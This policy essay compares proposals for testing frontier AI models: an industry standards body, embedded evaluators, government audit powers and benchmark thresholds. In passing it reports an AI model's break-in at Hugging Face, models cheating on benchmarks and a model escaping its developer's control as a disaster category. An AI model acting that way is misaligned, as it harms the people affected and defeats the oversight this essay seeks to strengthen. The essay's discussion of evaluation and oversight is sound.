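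*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports another reason from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who thinks one careless company could endanger the public even if all the others behaved well. If so, a careful company would want rules mainly to restrain its rivals. Porter's thesis therefore helps explain the plans' timing but is a poor guide to their contents.

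The plans differ in who writes the test, who runs it, who sees the results and what happens if a model fails. Here is one example of each type:

| Plan | Who writes the test | Who runs it | Who sees the results | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry: the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI | The Authority sets the testing standards | Outside testers, and perhaps the Authority | No rule announced | No enforcement powers announced |
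| Independent evaluators inside companies | The evaluators choose their methods | The evaluators | The company's board, and the public after redactions | Bad publicity, but no power to block |
| Law: Anthropic's draft federal bill | The developer, at first | The developer, with reviews by registered evaluators | The public gets reports, and the government hears of urgent risks | The government can ask a judge to halt the model in extreme cases |
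| Voluntary accord: the Paris call | Signatories develop common technical standards | Independent testers, for some tests | Signatories promise to disclose capabilities and risks | No clear means of enforcement |

### A regulator run by the industry

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an American organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before release. He wanted industry to provide most of the money, because the organisation would need excellent engineers and a lot of computing power. He based the idea on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three companies were working on the idea.

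Nine days later, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (The Information, 2026) reported that the companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), the companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration.

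The Authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, spell out how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and certify auditors. The working group hadn't decided whether the Authority should also run tests itself. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, already does some of this work, but 李 reports that some group members doubt it has enough resources.

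The comparison with FINRA makes the plan look stronger than it is. American brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA. A federal agency approves FINRA's rules, and FINRA can expel a firm from the business. An AI company that disliked a decision by the Standards Authority could presumably resign and keep selling its model. Customers might care, particularly if insurers or governments required certified models, but the pressure to comply would then come from those customers, insurers or governments.

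The same three companies founded an older body, the Frontier Model Forum, with Microsoft. Somebody who had worked with the Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating a new organisation, without solving the problem. Publishing comparable scores for every member's models would be a good way for the Authority to show that it is not such an organisation.

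### Evaluators inside the company

Independent evaluators have concentrated on access. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks every frontier company to let outside evaluators work inside it on five conditions:

1. The evaluators are independent. AI companies don't own or govern them or give them other significant business, and no payment depends on what they find.
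2. Each company takes in several evaluation organisations and encourages them to report where they disagree with each other and with the company's staff.
3. The evaluators can publish their methods, their findings and the terms of their access, after a time-limited process for removing sensitive details.
4. The company can't punish them for unflattering conclusions, whether by suing them or by cutting off their funding.
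5. They get the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, except to customers' data.

Several signatories run evaluation organisations and stand to get more work from this. But the first condition would cost some of them business, and the third would expose their methods to criticism.

*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, which is itself becoming an embedded evaluator, explains why testing a finished model shortly before release isn't enough. A company may use a model internally long before selling it, and a badly behaved model could do harm in the meantime. The paper points out that the behaviour behind OpenAI's break-in at the software company Hugging Face arose well before the final version. Some risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model, and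 benchmark scores can't reveal those risks.

That is a good argument for access, but Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) argues that access doesn't guarantee useful results. Suppose an evaluator spends three months inside a company with permission to read everything and reports that it found no serious problem. Readers still don't know which tests it ran, in which harness, how many times, or whether it looked at forty transcripts or forty thousand. They would have to trust the evaluator's judgement, as they previously trusted the company's, rather than rely on Porter's fixed rules.

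A standard for the report would help. *Audit Cards* (2025), which draws on 25 earlier works about AI evaluation, proposes six kinds of information:

- who the auditors are
- what they set out to evaluate
- which methods they used
- which resources they could access
- what protected the integrity of the process
- how somebody can review the findings.

Most of these would fit on a page. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's AI Safety Institute, also asks evaluators to report uncertainty and likely sources of error, but lets them withhold details that could enable misuse or spoil the evaluation.

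An evaluator can analyse facts that someone else has generated. *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* separates these two tasks, and tentatively suggests that outsiders should generate only a small part of the facts relevant to a risk analysis. For capability scores, the company could run the benchmark and give the evaluator the complete records. If 10% of the attempts the company counted as successes were really cheating, an evaluator who read 30 of those attempts, chosen at random, would have a 1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96% chance of finding at least one case of cheating. Reading them would take much less work than running the whole benchmark again. But it would not reveal a skill that the model couldn't show in the company's harness, so the evaluator would also have to run some tests in its own.

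In the meantime, evaluators are in a weak position. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes their lopsided relationship with the companies, with no uniform rules and possible conflicts of interest. It also quotes Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit, on how hard it is to generalize results beyond a test's specific settings, a problem that better access won't fix.

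### What governments can demand

California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). The EU's AI Act already provides some of the necessary powers. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them using standardised protocols and tools. Article 92 lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and demand access to the model, including its source code. A developer that refuses can face a fine. But the Act doesn't contain the protocols, so Article 55 depends on standards that evaluators are still writing.

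The United States has official guidance but fewer obligations. NIST's draft guide to benchmark evaluation is voluntary. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026), Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the AI industry, writes that there is also a federal framework for evaluating which frontier models companies can release, and that almost nobody knows what is in it. The campaign group Protect Democracy requested the policy and sued to get it, but the 132 pages of records the government sent disclosed only a small part. Keeping dangerous test questions secret is reasonable, but it's hard to see why the rules for choosing and running a test should be secret too. A developer could pass or fail under such a framework without outsiders knowing what it had to do.

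Anthropic has proposed two rather different versions of a law. It first shared a draft bill with members of Congress, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises. Developers would test their own models for serious risks, and evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would regularly review the developers and their models. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of one of the listed types would have 72 hours to tell the Department. The government could stop a model only by convincing a federal judge in Washington that a disaster was foreseeable in the near term. The disaster would have to kill or badly hurt more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and result from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

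That is a very high bar. Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents that leading companies had recently disclosed reached it.

Amodei (2026) followed with his own statement on 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It lists testing and auditing among five principles for legislation, along with risk assessments, embedded evaluators and two kinds of limit on the speed of AI progress. In June, he had already compared AI models with aeroplanes and written that the government should block or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards. The November testing principle, as Stanton quotes it, calls for "rigorous, mandatory testing by government agencies and/or third-party organizations they license". The government could block internal training as well as commercial releases if the risk to the public was unacceptable, but only through a defined procedure, to avoid arbitrary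 and secretive decisions.

The essay differs from the draft bill on state law too. The bill would override some state rules on outside evaluation, risk disclosure and incident reports. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum and let states be stricter. The bill was an early, private draft, so Anthropic may have changed its mind since, or the bill may reflect what Amodei thought Congress would pass rather than what he would like.

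He also wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they follow the safety rules. By contrast, California's SB 813, as state senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have let private bodies certify AI models and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. That protection gives companies a reason to volunteer, but also a reason to prefer a lenient certifier. AB 1405, from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, addressed oversight of certifiers by proposing a state register of AI auditors and a way for people to report their misconduct. A lawsuit after an accident can also reveal faults that the auditor missed, which is a good reason not to treat a certificate as a full defence.

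Australia has gone furthest in separating the jobs. Its government announced on 10 November that frontier AI companies operating there would have to allow independent evaluation of their models. A new regulator would enforce this with "significant penalties", and the Australian AI Safety Institute would supply the technical expertise. But Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the announcement included no draft legislation, start date or threshold for deciding which models it covers.

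Voluntary accords are faster. In September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord, pledging to monitor what their systems can do and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Six countries and ten AI companies have backed the Paris call for AI safety and security, agreeing to allow some independent testing and to develop common technical standards. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere among the signatories, but the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta hadn't signed. These accords help by making it embarrassing for a company to refuse an evaluator, but a company could still meet such a pledge with a friendly evaluator, an easy test and a short report.

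### One set-up, several, or two scores?

A mandated benchmark with one procedure would stop companies from changing the test between reports. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI for a long time reported scores on 477 of the 500 tasks, while Anthropic eventually used all 500. A model that passes 80% of the 477 could score anywhere from 76.3% on the full set, if it fails the other 23 tasks, to 80.9%, if it passes them all. Anthropic also averaged five trials for one model, 25 for the next and five again for a later one. These differences make scores harder to compare, even if no company chose its settings to flatter a model.

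A mandate would also prevent a company from running six benchmarks and publishing only its four best results. Every company would have a reason to look for faults in the same test, since a mistake in it could lose any of them a sale.

The case against a single shared evaluation is that everyone would share its mistakes and developers would train their models to score well on it, as Goodhart's law predicts. A mandate makes both problems worse because laws are slow to change. A regulator may have to consult for a year before dropping a broken benchmark, which researchers can do in an afternoon.

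Car safety offers a way around this problem. Euro NCAP has published independent crash-test ratings since 1997. Manufacturers complained that its first tests were so severe that no car could get the top rating, but Volvo got it within months. Euro NCAP has toughened the tests several times since then, so five-star ratings from different years aren't comparable. An AI law could also allow tests to change by naming the body that maintains them and the rules it must follow, without writing the tests into the statute.

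The choice of harness is harder to settle, because a standard harness can understate the abilities of a model that its developer trained for a different one. One proposal is for an outside auditor to test the model in both a standard set-up and one supplied by the company. The company would submit its model at least a week before launch, and the auditor would publish both scores on launch day. OpenAI's playbook already treats the two kinds of result as separate claims, and OpenAI wants testers who compare systems under different optimised set-ups to label the result as a comparison of systems. The proposal would add a single outside auditor who runs both tests and commits, before seeing the scores, to publishing them.

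This would have prevented most of the confusion over Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. It also lets the company show what its own engineering adds.

A week leaves little time for long tasks. At about 20 hours each, FrontierSWE's 170 runs would take just over four days on 34 machines, so testing two set-ups would take more than eight days, although an auditor with more machines could finish sooner. The auditor also has to check that the company's set-up doesn't contain solutions to the tasks, and that the submitted model is the one customers will get. If the company chooses the benchmarks, it can still leave out the ones it does badly on, so the standard should fix a core list.

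The largest problem is that a company may not want its model to score well. A company that wants to sell a coding model will supply the best harness it has. But if the test measures whether a model can help an amateur grow a virus, and a high score would delay the release, the company has a reason to supply a mediocre harness. The auditor might then publish 40% for the standard set-up and 42% for the company's. Readers would find the agreement reassuring, even though a determined user with better tools could reach 65%.

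For dangerous capabilities, the auditor should therefore build the strong set-up itself, with the company's help, and the company should have to hand over any harness that did better in its own tests. The relevant score is then the higher of the two. Taking the higher of two noisy scores overstates capability by about 1 point on average if both set-ups are equally good and each score has an independent standard error of 2 points, which is acceptable in a safety test.

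If one auditor runs both set-ups, the results also provide no evidence that another auditor would get the same scores. To check this, a second auditor could repeat a random tenth of the tasks each time. The AI Evaluator Forum's second condition is that each company should have several evaluators, but their scores could be compared only if they ran some of the same tests, which evaluators who specialise in different risks normally won't do.

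### Would the leading companies write the rules for their rivals?

In September, Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. According to The Straits Times, he thinks AI needs guardrails and sees the disagreement as being about who writes the rules and whom they protect. Cohere later signed the Paris call, which fits his claim that he doesn't object to standards as such.

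His worry has precedents. In 1980, a US fire-safety association was about to vote on allowing plastic pipes for electrical wiring in its model code. Makers of steel pipes recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court refused to give the steel-pipe makers immunity from antitrust law in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* (1988), but by then the makers of plastic pipes had spent years without approval.

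An AI standards body could do this more quietly. If three companies that sell closed models write the rules, they might require developers to be able to withdraw a model after release, which is impossible for an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The requirement might be justified for a really dangerous model, but outsiders would have trouble telling the safety reason from the commercial one. 李 reports that Meta and many open-source developers weren't expected to be part of the Standards Authority's first round of evaluations, though its rules could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. The Authority would also set the benchmarks for deciding when this happens. Those developers could end up under rules they had no part in writing.

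The cost of audits can also keep rivals out. A full audit costing $2 million would take 0.2% of the research budget of a company that spends $1 billion a year on research, but 10% for one that spends $20 million. Anthropic's framework avoids this by covering only companies that develop very large models and have annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. However, this would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model.

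The best reply to Gomez is that private evaluation already favours the leaders. A newcomer can't expect people to believe its self-reported scores the way a famous company can. In DARPA's speech contests, a neutral test let an approach that linguists had dismissed beat the established one. A small developer with an excellent model should want to take the same test as Google, as long as someone other than Google wrote it.

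Antitrust law also leaves more room for common measurement than for some other joint projects AI companies want. American courts usually weigh the benefits of a joint technical standard against its effects on competition. An agreement among competitors to slow down their work is much closer to an agreement to limit output, which courts treat harshly. Companies that need legal permission to slow down together shouldn't claim they also need it to agree on the number of trials in a coding test.

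The leading companies need to help set the standards because they know the most about running their models, but they shouldn't have a majority of the votes on the standards body. The body should publish its drafts, the objections it receives and its reasons for rejecting them. Smaller developers and outside researchers should be able to appeal its decisions. Governments should decide which models need testing and what happens when one fails, since a private body has no good claim to make those decisions for the public. Evaluators shouldn't depend on the tested company for their next contract.

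### When a law depends on one score

Amodei's fifth principle would let the government block a model if its capabilities had passed certain limits and its safeguards had not improved to match. Someone would have to decide when a model has passed a limit, and the simplest rule would be a benchmark score written into the law.

Suppose a law requires extra safeguards for any model that scores 60% or more on a test of hacking skill, and the score has a standard error of 2 points. A model with a true score of 62% will fall below the line in about 16% of runs. If its developer can take the test five times and submit the lowest score, the chance of avoiding the safeguards rises to 1 − 0.84⁵ ≈ 58%. An honest developer might also fall below the line unintentionally because it didn't work very hard on the harness.

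The law would also have to specify the harness. At the same effort setting on ARC-AGI-3, Astra would have been below an 80% threshold in one harness and far above it in the other.

Correcting the test causes another problem. If 20 of the 100 hacking tasks are broken and unsolvable, a model that solves 50 tasks scores 50%. When the test's owner removes the broken tasks, the same model scores 50/80 = 62.5%, which is over the legal limit of 60%. The regulator could keep the old version with its known faults, or choose a new limit and explain the change.

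Even a precise score may not measure what the law is about. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* advises policymakers to ask what someone is claiming, what the test measured, and whether the two match. Its example is GPQA, a respected benchmark of science questions that people often cite to support inflated claims about reasoning. Similarly, a legislator who wants to prevent cyberattacks wants to know what an attacker could do with the model against a defended network, and a score of 60% on a set of exercises is at best a clue to that.

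The EU's AI Act uses a number more modestly. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ elementary calculations, but the developer can contest this, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Training computation is easier to count than capability and harder to fake. It's a poor guide to danger, because better training methods produce the same ability with fewer calculations. That matters less when the number is used only to choose which developers must answer further questions.

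A capability score could work in the same way, with the burden of proof on the developer. The regulator would ask whether the test result rules out a true score of 60% or higher, rather than whether the model scored 60%. With a standard error of 2 points and 95% confidence, a model would have to score below 60 − 1.645 × 2 ≈ 56.7% to avoid review. A model with a true score of 62% would then avoid review in only about 0.4% of runs, or 2% if its developer submitted the lowest of five. However, a model with a true score of 56% would be reviewed about 36% of the time. That false alarm rate would be hard to defend if a high score meant an automatic ban, but it seems acceptable if a review means a few weeks of further testing by people who have to publish their reasons.
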